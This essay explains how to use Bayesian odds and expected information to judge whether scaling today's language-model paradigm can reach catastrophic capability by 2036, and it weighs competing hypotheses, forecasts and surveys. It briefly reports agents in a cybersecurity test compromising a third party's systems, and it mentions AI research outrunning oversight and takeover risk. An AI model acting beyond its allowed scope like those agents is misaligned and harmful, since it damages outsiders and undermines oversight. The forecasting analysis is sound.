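# How to update on evidence about whether an AI paradigm can scale to catastrophic capability, and which observations to track

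## What the question asks and how evidence changes a probability

Developers build nearly all of today's leading artificial intelligence (AI) systems by training a large neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict text, and then training it further by rewarding good results. A paradigm is a general way of building AI systems, such as this one. Scaling means improving systems within a paradigm through more computing power, more data and incremental changes in method. People disagree about whether scaling the present paradigm can produce AI capable of causing a catastrophe. Anyone who has to act before that dispute ends needs an estimate of the probability that it can, and some idea of how much each new result should change that estimate.

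The question is no longer only about the future. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk scale. It was the first model the company had rated that high, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It is still unclear whether the same methods lead to dangerous ability across many domains and, if so, how soon.

### How current systems are made

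*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, describes the standard recipe, which begins with pretraining. Developers take a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and train it on a very large body of human-made data. The network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, or parameters, to reduce the error. The network learns a good deal of grammar and chemistry without anyone programming them in, because they help it predict the text.

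Several stages of fine-tuning follow, and the most important is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model, or an automatic check such as whether code runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, in which they try different strategies and correct mistakes. Genewein and colleagues note that over the past year these later stages have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more. An argument about the limits of predicting human text therefore covers only part of how a 2026 model is trained.

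The parameters stay frozen after training, but developers can still get more out of the model by using more computation when it runs. They can let it reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and search them for the best. They also connect it to tools and document stores. An agent is a model running in a loop with software. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists work this allows, including updating customer records, analysing scientific data, and installing and testing software.

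Scaling includes better algorithms as well as more hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as less computation is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". The efficiency factor comes largely from many small changes of method, so some new ideas count as scaling, and it is not obvious how big an idea has to be before it no longer does.

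### What counts as a paradigm

The current paradigm is the large language model, pretrained on data and then trained by reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that this approach in its current form will not reach human-level general intelligence. The missing ingredients they list include near-unlimited context (how much material a model can work with at once), working memory, and continual learning (learning that continues after a model's release). They class these as evolutions of the current paradigm because a large research community is already working on them with frontier-scale models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures or training procedures. Their examples include spiking neurons, analogue computing and pretraining by reinforcement learning.

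This is a reasonable way to divide up a research field, but it works poorly for forecasting. Whether something counts as an evolution depends partly on how many people are working on it, and that number changes. A radical idea becomes an evolution once the large companies adopt it. Borderline cases are also sorted inconsistently. Mamba and S4, designs that could replace the transformer's central mechanism, are listed as evolutions although they are different architectures, and world models (internal representations of how an environment behaves) appear in both categories.

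Suppose that in 2028 a company releases a language model that updates its own parameters every day from experience and is far more capable than anything before it. One observer will conclude that the paradigm scaled, and another that it hit a wall and needed a new idea. They agree on all the facts, so examining the model further can't settle their disagreement.

The remedy is to define the paradigm's boundaries before the evidence comes in. One workable convention counts a system as part of the paradigm if its core is a large network pretrained on data and then trained by reinforcement learning, even if developers add memory, tools or continual learning. A system that skips either stage belongs to a successor paradigm. This broad definition makes the claim that the paradigm suffices easier to satisfy and therefore less informative. But a narrow definition is worse for anyone concerned with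 risk, because the paradigm could "fail" on a technicality while the same companies build the dangerous system on the same hardware.

### Catastrophic capability

A catastrophic capability is an ability that could cause or enable mass harm. The usual examples are large-scale cyberattack, help with biological weapons, and automated AI research that outruns human oversight. Documents differ on how much harm counts as "mass". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk, at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars in damage. Two forecasters could give very different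 probabilities for "catastrophe" simply because one used OpenAI's threshold and the other used California's.

Developers cannot test for deaths, so they test for abilities that might lead to them. A model meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Someone can accept that a model meets the threshold and still doubt that it could kill thousands of people, because that is a further inference.

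Catastrophic capability also differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches people across most cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, points out that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI, however AGI is defined. For example, a system could be excellent at hacking into businesses but poor at running one. The consensus that today's recipe falls short of AGI therefore leaves open much of the question of whether that recipe can reach catastrophic capability. The consensus is more directly relevant to general catastrophic capability, meaning dangerous ability across many domains, than to dangerous ability in a single domain such as cyberattack.

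### Four questions that are easily confused

People arguing about AI risk often conflate four questions: whether the paradigm can reach a catastrophic capability, when it will, whether anyone will deploy the resulting system, and whether harm will follow. Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when an AGI capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it starts to measurably affect society. They observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

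Whether a paradigm can scale to catastrophic capability and when it will do so are separate questions, because scaling requires money, chips and electricity. A paradigm might be sufficient in principle but never reach that capability because nobody can pay for the last thousandfold increase in scale. Genewein and colleagues suggest that the central question about scaling beyond human level may be whether it can continue for long enough, rather than whether it would suffice. A forecast also needs a date, such as "by the end of 2030", because without one it can never turn out wrong.

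Deployment can lag behind capability. When American factories electrified, productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues warn against expecting such a gap for software, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A developer may also hold a system back on purpose. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, and at first planned to offer the most advanced cyber functions only to a small group of testers.

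Causing harm takes more than capability, because a real attacker has to get past the model's safeguards and then past the defenders. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of the two models on a simulated company network with their cyber safeguards switched off. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

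Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a certain capability will exist by some date, a 50% chance that someone will then deploy it with weak safeguards, and a 10% chance that mass harm will follow from that. The chance that all three happen is 3%. Two people who share these views could seem to disagree if one quoted the 60% and the other quoted the 3%.

The stages also don't always come in order. In what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised a third party's systems, even though no customer was using them for an attack. A chain that runs only through public deployment omits such routes, so the 3% is too low to the extent that they matter. Evidence about scaling mainly helps us estimate whether and when a capability will arrive. Deployment and harm also depend on safeguards, defenders, law, and the choices of a few companies.

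### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, 75% is 3 to 1, and 10% is 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. As an illustration, suppose the starting odds are 1 to 1 that scaling the paradigm leads to general catastrophic capability rather than falling short. We then see a test result that had a 60% chance of appearing by now if scaling suffices and a 20% chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying the starting odds by 3 gives new odds of 3 to 1, so the probability that scaling suffices rises from 50% to 75%.

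Counting cases shows why. Imagine 100 worlds where scaling suffices and 100 where it falls short. The result appears in 60 of the worlds where scaling suffices and 20 of the others. Someone who has seen the result must be in one of those 80 worlds, and scaling suffices in 60 of them, or three quarters.

The starting probability still matters. A sceptic who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and accepts the same ratio moves to odds of 3 to 9, which is 25%. The sceptic and the person now at 75% have responded to the evidence equally well, and they still disagree only because they started from different probabilities.

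Now suppose the result had a 90% chance of appearing under either hypothesis. The ratio is 1, so the odds don't change, however impressive the result is. If people who expect scaling to fail also expected one more year of gains, a new model that beats last year's on a familiar benchmark gives them no reason to change their minds. A result that had only a 2% chance under each hypothesis doesn't favor either one, though it may suggest that both are wrong.

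The absence of a result is also evidence. If the result with the 60% and 20% chances fails to appear, the ratio is 40/80, or one half, and even odds fall to 1 to 2, about 33%. Before looking, the forecaster had a 40% chance of ending at 75% and a 60% chance of ending at 33%, for a weighted average of 50%, the starting probability. A forecaster who expects the next result to raise or lower their probability on average should have changed it already.

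Choosing the inputs to a Bayesian update is harder than doing the arithmetic. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay from the forum LessWrong, argues that the main difficulty is conditioning, which means supposing a hypothesis is true in enough mechanical detail to work out what else one would see. This is easy for a biased coin but hard for a rival theory of AI progress. As a demanding minimum, the essay suggests being able to state the other side's view well enough to pass for someone who holds it. A person who thinks scaling will fail still has to estimate how likely this month's result would have been if scaling were going to succeed.

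Nobody can measure that likelihood, so the ratios on this question are judgements. They are still useful because they show where people disagree. Two people at 20% and 80% may find that they give every recent result the same ratio and differ only in their starting probabilities. Or they may find a single result that one of them gives a ratio of 10 and the other a ratio of 1, so they can focus their discussion on that result.

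Ratios from several observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent given each hypothesis. The essay's example is a theory that did not predict GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, or how well developers could steer such a model by training it on human feedback. That failure counts against the theory, but each later paper with one more steering technique hardly adds to it, because once the original method worked, almost any theory would have predicted that related methods would work too. Two independent results with a ratio of 3 each take even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second result was equally likely under both hypotheses given the first, its ratio is 1, and the probability stays at the 75% reached after the first result.

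## Listing the live hypotheses and giving each a starting probability

A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and each has to be definite enough to make some observations more probable than others. "AI will keep scaling" and "AI will hit a wall" are too vague for that. One person who predicts a wall might expect it next year and another in 2040, and they may disagree about whether AI could help researchers get past it. The same test result could therefore surprise one and not the other.

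The sufficiency hypothesis is that scaling the present paradigm can produce general catastrophic capability. The indirect sufficiency hypothesis is that scaling can't do this itself, but will automate enough AI research to find a different kind of AI that can. The insufficiency hypothesis is that scaling can't produce this capability and won't greatly speed up the search for an AI that has it. The catch-all hypothesis is that the truth is something not on this list.

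The cut-off date here is the end of 2036, which allows about ten more years of scaling. Language models that would only reach catastrophic capability in 2045 therefore count as falling short.

Sarma and colleagues note that people on both sides of the scaling dispute expect benchmark scores to keep rising. The hypotheses differ in their other predictions. If scaling suffices, models should fail less often on unfamiliar tasks as well as on practised ones. Under indirect sufficiency, some of those failures persist, but AI research gets much faster, including research on designs other than language models. Under insufficiency, the failures persist and new designs arrive only as fast as people think of them.

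Under sufficiency, models may become general in small steps, or a lopsided system may become general within a single generation. These share a hypothesis here because both imply the same answer on scaling. Someone mainly concerned with how much warning there will be should split them, since steady gains are visible along the way and a sudden jump may not be visible beforehand.

### The case for sufficiency

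Sarma and colleagues call the dispute over whether scaling is enough the "capability crux". A crux is a specific question on which people's forecasts depend. This one has two parts: whether scaling will keep producing gains, and whether those gains lead to general intelligence. A sceptic can accept that the gains will continue but deny that they lead to general intelligence.

The argument for yes on both begins with scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's prediction error falls as computing power and data grow. These are power laws, so each doubling of an input removes about the same fraction of the error. If each doubling removed 5%, ten doublings (about a thousandfold increase) would leave about 60% of the error. The laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and defenders of sufficiency see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular scale. One kind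 of system, trained in one way, has also become competent at coding, mathematics and medicine, which suggests that it learned something general.

The heads of the large AI companies mostly hold this view. Sarma and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of a Nobel laureate in several fields within one to two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, put progress towards AGI at "70 to 80%", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). He expects AGI to be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Both men have access to unreleased models, but they also run companies that raise money on such expectations, so their confidence is weaker evidence than that access might suggest.

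The blogger Scott Alexander makes a simpler argument in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He writes that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, so at some point the series will pass human intelligence. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the idea of greater-than-human intelligence is confused. It is much weaker against a sceptic about scaling, because it assumes that whatever turned GPT-3 into GPT-6 will keep working. The series could also level off below human intelligence in the respects that matter.

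The case is weakest at the step from falling error to general ability, because nobody knows how the error that scaling laws describe relates to what a system can do in situations unlike its training. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. If models trained at that scale can handle novel reasoning, questions of cause and effect, and long, multi-step problems, that would strongly support sufficiency, while brittle performance on such tasks would strongly support insufficiency.

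### The case for indirect sufficiency

A language model might lack something essential and still be very good at AI research, because much of that research can be scored. A researcher changes the training method, runs it, and sees whether the error went down. A system with little originality could propose thousands of changes, test them all and keep the few that work, without anyone needing to trust its judgement.

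In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of lectures from November, Paul Christiano (2026) expects much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. His argument supports both sufficiency and indirect sufficiency because it doesn't depend on whether the systems this research eventually produces are still language models.

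Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI "takeoff" estimates how long this feedback would keep accelerating progress, given assumptions about how quickly AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training becomes more efficient. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary, the time from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can fully replace researchers may be only a few years under a wide range of assumptions, because partial automation speeds up the work that leads to further automation. They add that the result depends mostly on the rate and ceiling of automation, which are both very uncertain. A forecaster can therefore use the model to work out the implications of a belief about automation, but it offers little evidence that the belief is correct.

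Improving language models is also different from replacing them. AI could take over all the work of improving language models and only reach their ceiling sooner. If that ceiling were below general catastrophic capability and the work produced no successor, the insufficiency hypothesis would be true even though AI did almost all of the companies' research.

Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives a reason to expect that outcome. It argues that current AI is good at prediction within an existing framework, but a paradigm shift replaces the framework with a simpler one whose consequences nobody has explored. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell reduced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism to four equations. These implied waves that no one had detected and that later became the basis for radio. A system trained on electromagnetic measurements might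 have predicted them all and never found radio. Sarma and colleagues describe the corresponding view about AI, that current models may be unable to invent the architecture that would surpass them, so people would have to.

Matching Maxwell may be too high a standard. Many advances in AI have been modest ideas that turned out to work at scale, and a tireless experimenter could find more of them. But an immature design usually looks worse than a mature one when both run on a small budget, so an automated search that keeps whatever currently scores best could repeatedly reject the right successor. Indirect sufficiency therefore requires AI to help choose what to keep pursuing through a long stretch of unpromising results, as well as to help with the experiments.

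### The case for insufficiency

In *My AGI safety research* (4 December 2026), Steven Byrnes argues that the "secret sauce" of human intelligence is a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. The 2025 edition says that nobody yet knows how the algorithm works, but that someone will eventually reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar, and that AGI and superintelligence will follow. Byrnes describes the new version as a copy of the old with minor updates, so another year of progress in language models has left his view almost unchanged.

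Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, agrees about language models and proposes a specific alternative. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes it as two bets. The first is on world models, which learn how the world behaves by observing it. LeCun's design for these, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses its observations into an abstract summary and predicts the summary, whereas a language model predicts the next word. The second is on reinforcement learning, in which a system uses the world model to simulate an action before trying it. Meta's V-JEPA 2, an early version, enabled a robot to move particular objects on command, even though it had not seen them before. LeCun is now pursuing this work at his own company, AMI Labs. Sarma and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate that human-level AI would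 take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer.

The best evidence for this side is that AI systems need far more experience than people do. A writer for Transformer needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida licence. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, and it still makes odd mistakes. Language models have been trained on many books about driving but can't drive. On this view, evolution gave people a way to learn from little experience, and more text and chips will not reproduce it.

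That argument is strong for tasks where experience is scarce, but much weaker where a company can generate millions of practice problems and check the answers automatically. Someone planning mass harm may need only abilities that can be trained this second way. Transformer also acknowledges that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field is now back in an age of research, "just with big computers". R&D World reports a narrower objection from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, that scaling laws are only observed regularities, like Moore's law, and can end. He is right, and this is a reason to doubt any confident extrapolation, but it does not show where the scaling trend will end.

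The definition of the paradigm must require a language model at the core, so that a system built on LeCun's JEPA counts as a successor. If the definition required only a large network pretrained on data and then trained by reinforcement learning, a scaled-up JEPA could qualify, and LeCun's success would be counted as a success for the approach he rejects.

The hypothesis that the current paradigm is insufficient offers limited reassurance, because a new paradigm could arrive soon. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed and asks how long it would take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb: if something has gone on for *n* years, the chance that it ends within the next *m* years is *m*/(*n* + *m*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally important idea is one quarter within three years and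 one half within nine. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, those chances are reached in about five years and sixteen years. He adds that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up. The hardware now exists, and a company willing to bet on a new design could give it enormous computing power at once.

The rule is fragile because its answer depends on which past discovery one counts from. Someone who thinks the missing idea is as deep as the multi-layer perceptron, the 1967 ancestor of today's networks, has to count from 59 years ago, and the rule then gives a one-in-four chance of another such discovery within about twenty years. The next big idea also might not be the missing one. Alexander expects that if scaling stalled, the companies would spend a few months trying proposals they already had and then resume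 progress. That requires one of the proposals to work, and if Byrnes is right that nobody understands the relevant algorithm, the proposals may not include it. Still, even a forecaster who is sure that the current paradigm is insufficient should not give a near-zero probability to general catastrophic capability by 2036.

### Dangers in a single domain

All four hypotheses concern general catastrophic capability, and any of them is compatible with a system that is dangerous in only one field. Cyberattack is the clearest case. A model can practise attacking software endlessly and get a reliable score, because each attack either works or fails, and even sceptics expect present methods to do well under those conditions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a retrospective on the year since the book of the same name came out, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) say that AI first reached nation-state-level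 hacking ability in March 2026, with Anthropic's model Mythos. Someone can accept that claim and still agree with LeCun about human-level intelligence.

Biology also needs its own forecast, although it differs in that an attacker has to make something physical. A model might guide a novice through known laboratory procedures without producing any original ideas. As an illustration, a forecaster certain of insufficiency might give a 40% chance that language models will provide serious help with a biological weapon by 2036, while one certain of sufficiency might give 80%. Learning which hypothesis is true would therefore change the forecast but not settle it.

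Some people who confuse the two questions mistake each new hacking result for proof that the paradigm is general, while others wrongly dismiss the result because the same model fails a children's riddle.

### Telling a dead hypothesis from an unpopular one

Forecasters can't track every hypothesis indefinitely, so they need a rule for dropping one. Popularity is a poor rule, as the history of neural networks shows. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, a simple brain-inspired learning program, in the late 1950s. By 1971, as Transformer recounts, the field had largely turned to hand-written rules. Researchers had abandoned Rosenblatt's approach before anyone had computers powerful enough to test it at a large scale. Every large language model today descends from it.

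A hypothesis stops being live when things happen that it made very improbable. To fall from 25% to 1%, it needs a combined likelihood ratio of about 1 to 33 against it. Three independent results, each three times as probable under the alternatives, would lower it to about 1.2%. A single unfavorable result is rarely that strong, even if many people change their minds over the course of a year after reading about it.

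Defenders can also make a hypothesis useless for forecasting by revising it after every surprise until it predicts the same things as its rival. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, meaning systems that produce fluent text by matching patterns without understanding. As a forecast that such systems would stay shallow, it has done badly. Transformer, which is sympathetic to the sceptics, says the label stopped fitting long ago because of models' internal representations. If the claim is instead that no achievement would amount to understanding, no evidence could count against it, so it doesn't belong in a forecast.

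Evidence against one version of the insufficiency hypothesis need not refute the others. Byrnes's argument never depended on today's models being bad at anything in particular, so the results that ruled out cruder versions don't rule it out. This also makes it hard to test, and anyone who relies on it should name some things that language models will still be unable to do in 2030. Believers in sufficiency are tempted to protect their view too, by explaining each disappointment as a model that needed ten times more computing power.

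### Why the catch-all needs real weight

The two sorting questions cover most possibilities but leave some gaps. Indirect sufficiency requires AI to speed up the search for a successor and the search to succeed, so none of the three named hypotheses covers the case where AI speeds up the search enormously but it still finds nothing by 2036. A rival design might also arrive while language models were still improving, so that nobody ever learned how far they could have gone. Or "general" capability might be a bad category, with AI becoming dangerous in one field after another and remaining hopeless in others.

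Other gaps are harder to see. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford described the "problem of unconceived alternatives". Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its competitors, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argued from historical cases that it often wasn't. Charles Darwin, for example, explained heredity by proposing that all parts of the body shed particles, which collect in the reproductive organs. He had not conceived of anything like the genetics that replaced this theory.

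Stanford was writing about fundamental science, and his worry applies less to a pair of yes-or-no questions, but it applies fully to the explanations behind the answers. To estimate how probable a result would be if language models are insufficient, a forecaster has to imagine why they fall short. If the real reason is one nobody has thought of, those estimates will be wrong.

Extra starting weight on the catch-all helps a forecaster notice when the named hypotheses all predict poorly. To update more than two hypotheses, the forecaster multiplies each one's probability by the likelihood of the observation under it, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a result had a 2% chance under each of the three named hypotheses and a 20% chance under the catch-all. A catch-all that started at 10% would rise to about 53%, a clear signal to look for a new hypothesis. It would rise only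 to about 9% if it started at 1%, and it could never rise from zero.

The 20% catch-all in that example is awkward to update because a hypothesis without content doesn't predict anything. A workable habit is to give it a middling likelihood for most observations, so that its probability changes little in ordinary times and rises sharply when all the named hypotheses predict poorly. Once someone can describe the unlisted possibility, it should become a named hypothesis with its own predictions and part of the catch-all's probability.

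### Where starting probabilities can come from

Published forecasts are mostly about when AGI will arrive, while the four hypotheses are largely about how it will arrive. The forecasts still constrain the starting probabilities, as long as the forecaster accounts for each method's assumptions.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated how much computation it would take to train a system that could do what the brain does, and when someone could afford it. The anchors are biological reference points for that amount of computation. A low one is the computation a brain performs by age 32, which is about 10^24 operations if it performs about 10^15 per second. A high one is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history of animals, about 10^41 operations. Cotra spread her probability over several such anchors and compared them with projections of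 hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. Her median date was around 2050, which she brought forward to about 2040 in a 2022 revision. Sarma and colleagues report later analyses that put newer trend data into such models and get central estimates around 2030.

The width of that range matters more than the median. Training computation for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, so a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. At that pace, covering the 17 factors of ten between the lowest and highest anchors would take 22 to 28 years, and far longer if growth slowed. The method gives a reasoned range for how much scaling might be required, but it can't show whether scaling would be enough because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, it assumes that brain-sized computation leads to general intelligence. Using Cotra's distribution as evidence for sufficiency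 over insufficiency would therefore be circular.

Tom Davidson's 2021 "semi-informative priors" report estimated how likely AGI should seem to someone who knew only that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 and had not yet succeeded. Davidson treated each year as a trial. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next *m* years is *m*/(*k* + *n* + *m*), where *k* expresses initial scepticism as a number of imaginary years of failure. His central choice was a 1 in 300 chance of success in the first year, which makes *k* 299. As of 2020, this gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of 16/379, or about 4%. His overall central figure was 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%, because he also ran versions that count growth in researchers and computing power as extra trials.

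Lindy's law is the same formula with *k* set to zero. Over the ten years to the end of 2036, it gives a 53% chance of an idea as important as the transformer, while Davidson's calendar version, restarted from 2026, gives a less than 3% chance of AGI. The two concern different events, but most of the gap comes from the choice of clock and of initial scepticism, and data don't determine either choice. A base rate is useful for catching extreme starting points, such as one in a million or 99%, which need a justification that the history of technology doesn't supply. It matters little once there is a lot of specific evidence, and it never distinguishes one route to AGI from another.

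In the latest large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, from 2023, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047. The term means roughly machines that outperform people at every task. A year earlier, the median date was 2060. The 2023 median for "full automation of labor" was 2116.

That 69-year gap is hard to defend. Machines that outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, so the dates ought to be close together. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the time that economic deployment takes, but they also list it as a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the question changes the answer. Even for the same milestone, wording can move estimates by 10 to 15 years. They cite an analysis of older predictions, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless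 of when they were asked.

Forecasting platforms update faster than surveys. The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' predictions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has to define AGI by tests that someone can check. This sets a lower bar than most definitions, which probably explains part of the difference from the survey. Surveys and platforms can both inform starting probabilities because they report what informed people think, but neither covers whether AGI will come from scaling, from a successor that AI finds, or from one that people find.

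Investment is a less direct signal. Large technology companies were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure by 2025, while the most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade. The technology companies would lose heavily if scaling failed. But Sarma and colleagues warn that the biggest spenders are often the ones making the boldest forecasts, so the spending is not independent evidence for the forecasts. A company may also spend mainly because it fears a rival will get there first, even if it gives scaling only a modest probability of success.

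Starting from any of these sources also risks double counting evidence. A 2026 forecast already reflects 2025 test results, so anyone who starts from it and then updates on those results counts them twice. Cotra's and Davidson's reports mostly avoid this problem because they are older.

### The running example

No formula turns these materials into four probabilities. Christiano likewise says that there is no quantitative model or comparable set of past cases for estimating the risk of an AI takeover, and that any figure is somebody's opinion. The starting probabilities below are illustrative, and describe an imaginary forecaster who has heard the arguments but not yet taken into account any measurements of recent progress.

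This forecaster gives 40% to sufficiency, 25% to indirect sufficiency, 25% to insufficiency and 10% to the catch-all. Sufficiency gets the most because scaling has worked so far and nobody has shown where it stops. Indirect sufficiency and insufficiency differ on whether AI can help find a new paradigm, and they get equal shares because the arguments on that point are about evenly matched. The starting odds are therefore 8 to 5 for sufficiency relative to insufficiency, and 2 to 3 for sufficiency relative to the other three hypotheses combined.

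One can check the numbers by working out the dated forecast they imply. Sufficiency and indirect sufficiency, as defined, both mean that general catastrophic capability exists by the end of 2036. Under insufficiency, people might still find a successor in time, and the 30% allows for the chance that a new idea turns out to be the wrong one. The 40% for the catch-all is little more than a guess.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of general catastrophic capability by the end of 2036, if true | Contribution |
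|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Indirect sufficiency | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| Insufficiency | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Catch-all | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| Total | 100% | | 76.5% |

A total of about 77% is well above what the 2023 survey suggests, since a median of 2047 means less than 50% by 2036. The forecaster can defend part of the difference because the survey is three years old and a system could be catastrophically capable in many domains without outperforming people at every task. Someone who finds that defence too weak should lower the first two probabilities before looking at any new evidence.

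## Choosing observations that tell the hypotheses apart

A forecaster who starts at 77% has to decide which news to pay attention to. AI companies announce results almost every week, and most of them are about equally likely whether or not scaling suffices. The useful ones are diagnostic observations, which have likelihood ratios far from 1. Diagnostic observations are much easier to pick out before the results arrive.

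### Writing down the probabilities first

For each candidate observation, the forecaster describes it clearly enough that a stranger could judge whether it happened by a set deadline, then estimates its probability under each hypothesis. The next step is to rank the candidates by how much the forecaster can expect to learn from each.

The order matters because people who already know a result can usually explain why their own view predicted it. A written record also helps because, according to *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, someone without one may remember many small reactions that all pointed the same way and not notice that they were one reaction repeated.

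The usual unit for measuring what an observation teaches is the bit. One bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely. If the probability of "yes" is *p*, the uncertainty in the question, measured in bits, is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Uncertainty about whether a hypothesis is true, measured in bits, is 1 at 50% probability, about 0.47 at 90%, and 0 at certainty. The expected information from an observation is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

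Suppose we start with even odds that an AI paradigm can scale to catastrophic capability, and compare two things that might happen next year. A new model might set a record on a well-known benchmark (a standard set of test questions). Or an AI might invent a training method as good as one that human researchers found but the AI has never seen.

| Observation | Probability if scaling suffices | Probability if it falls short | 50% becomes, if seen | 50% becomes, if not seen | Expected information |
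|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark record | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% | 0.007 bits |
| AI invents a training method | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 31% | 0.21 bits |

The forecaster has a 35% chance of seeing the invention, the average of 0.6 and 0.1. The remaining uncertainty would be 0.59 bits if the invention appears (a probability of 86%) and 0.89 bits if it doesn't (31%), for a weighted average of 0.79 bits. The forecaster started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the expected gain is 0.21 bits, about thirty times as much as from the benchmark record.

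The record scores low because the forecaster gives it a 92.5% chance of happening, and it would move the probability by only about one point. A year without a record would lower the probability to 33%, almost as far as a failure to invent the method would, but the forecaster gives that only a 7.5% chance.

An observation can separate some of the four hypotheses but not others. The next table uses the starting probabilities of 40%, 25%, 25% and 10%, which contain 1.86 bits of uncertainty. The likelihoods are again illustrative, and the deadline is the end of 2028.

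| Observation | Sufficiency | Indirect sufficiency | Insufficiency | Catch-all | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark record | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.006 bits |
| AI invents a training method | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 bits |
| Models do as well on unfamiliar tasks as on practised ones | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.13 bits |

Seeing the invention would lower the probability of insufficiency from 25% to about 6%. It would leave the odds of sufficiency to indirect sufficiency at 8 to 5, because both hypotheses imply that AI becomes good at research. Success on unfamiliar tasks would raise the probability of sufficiency to 67% and lower that of indirect sufficiency to 14%.

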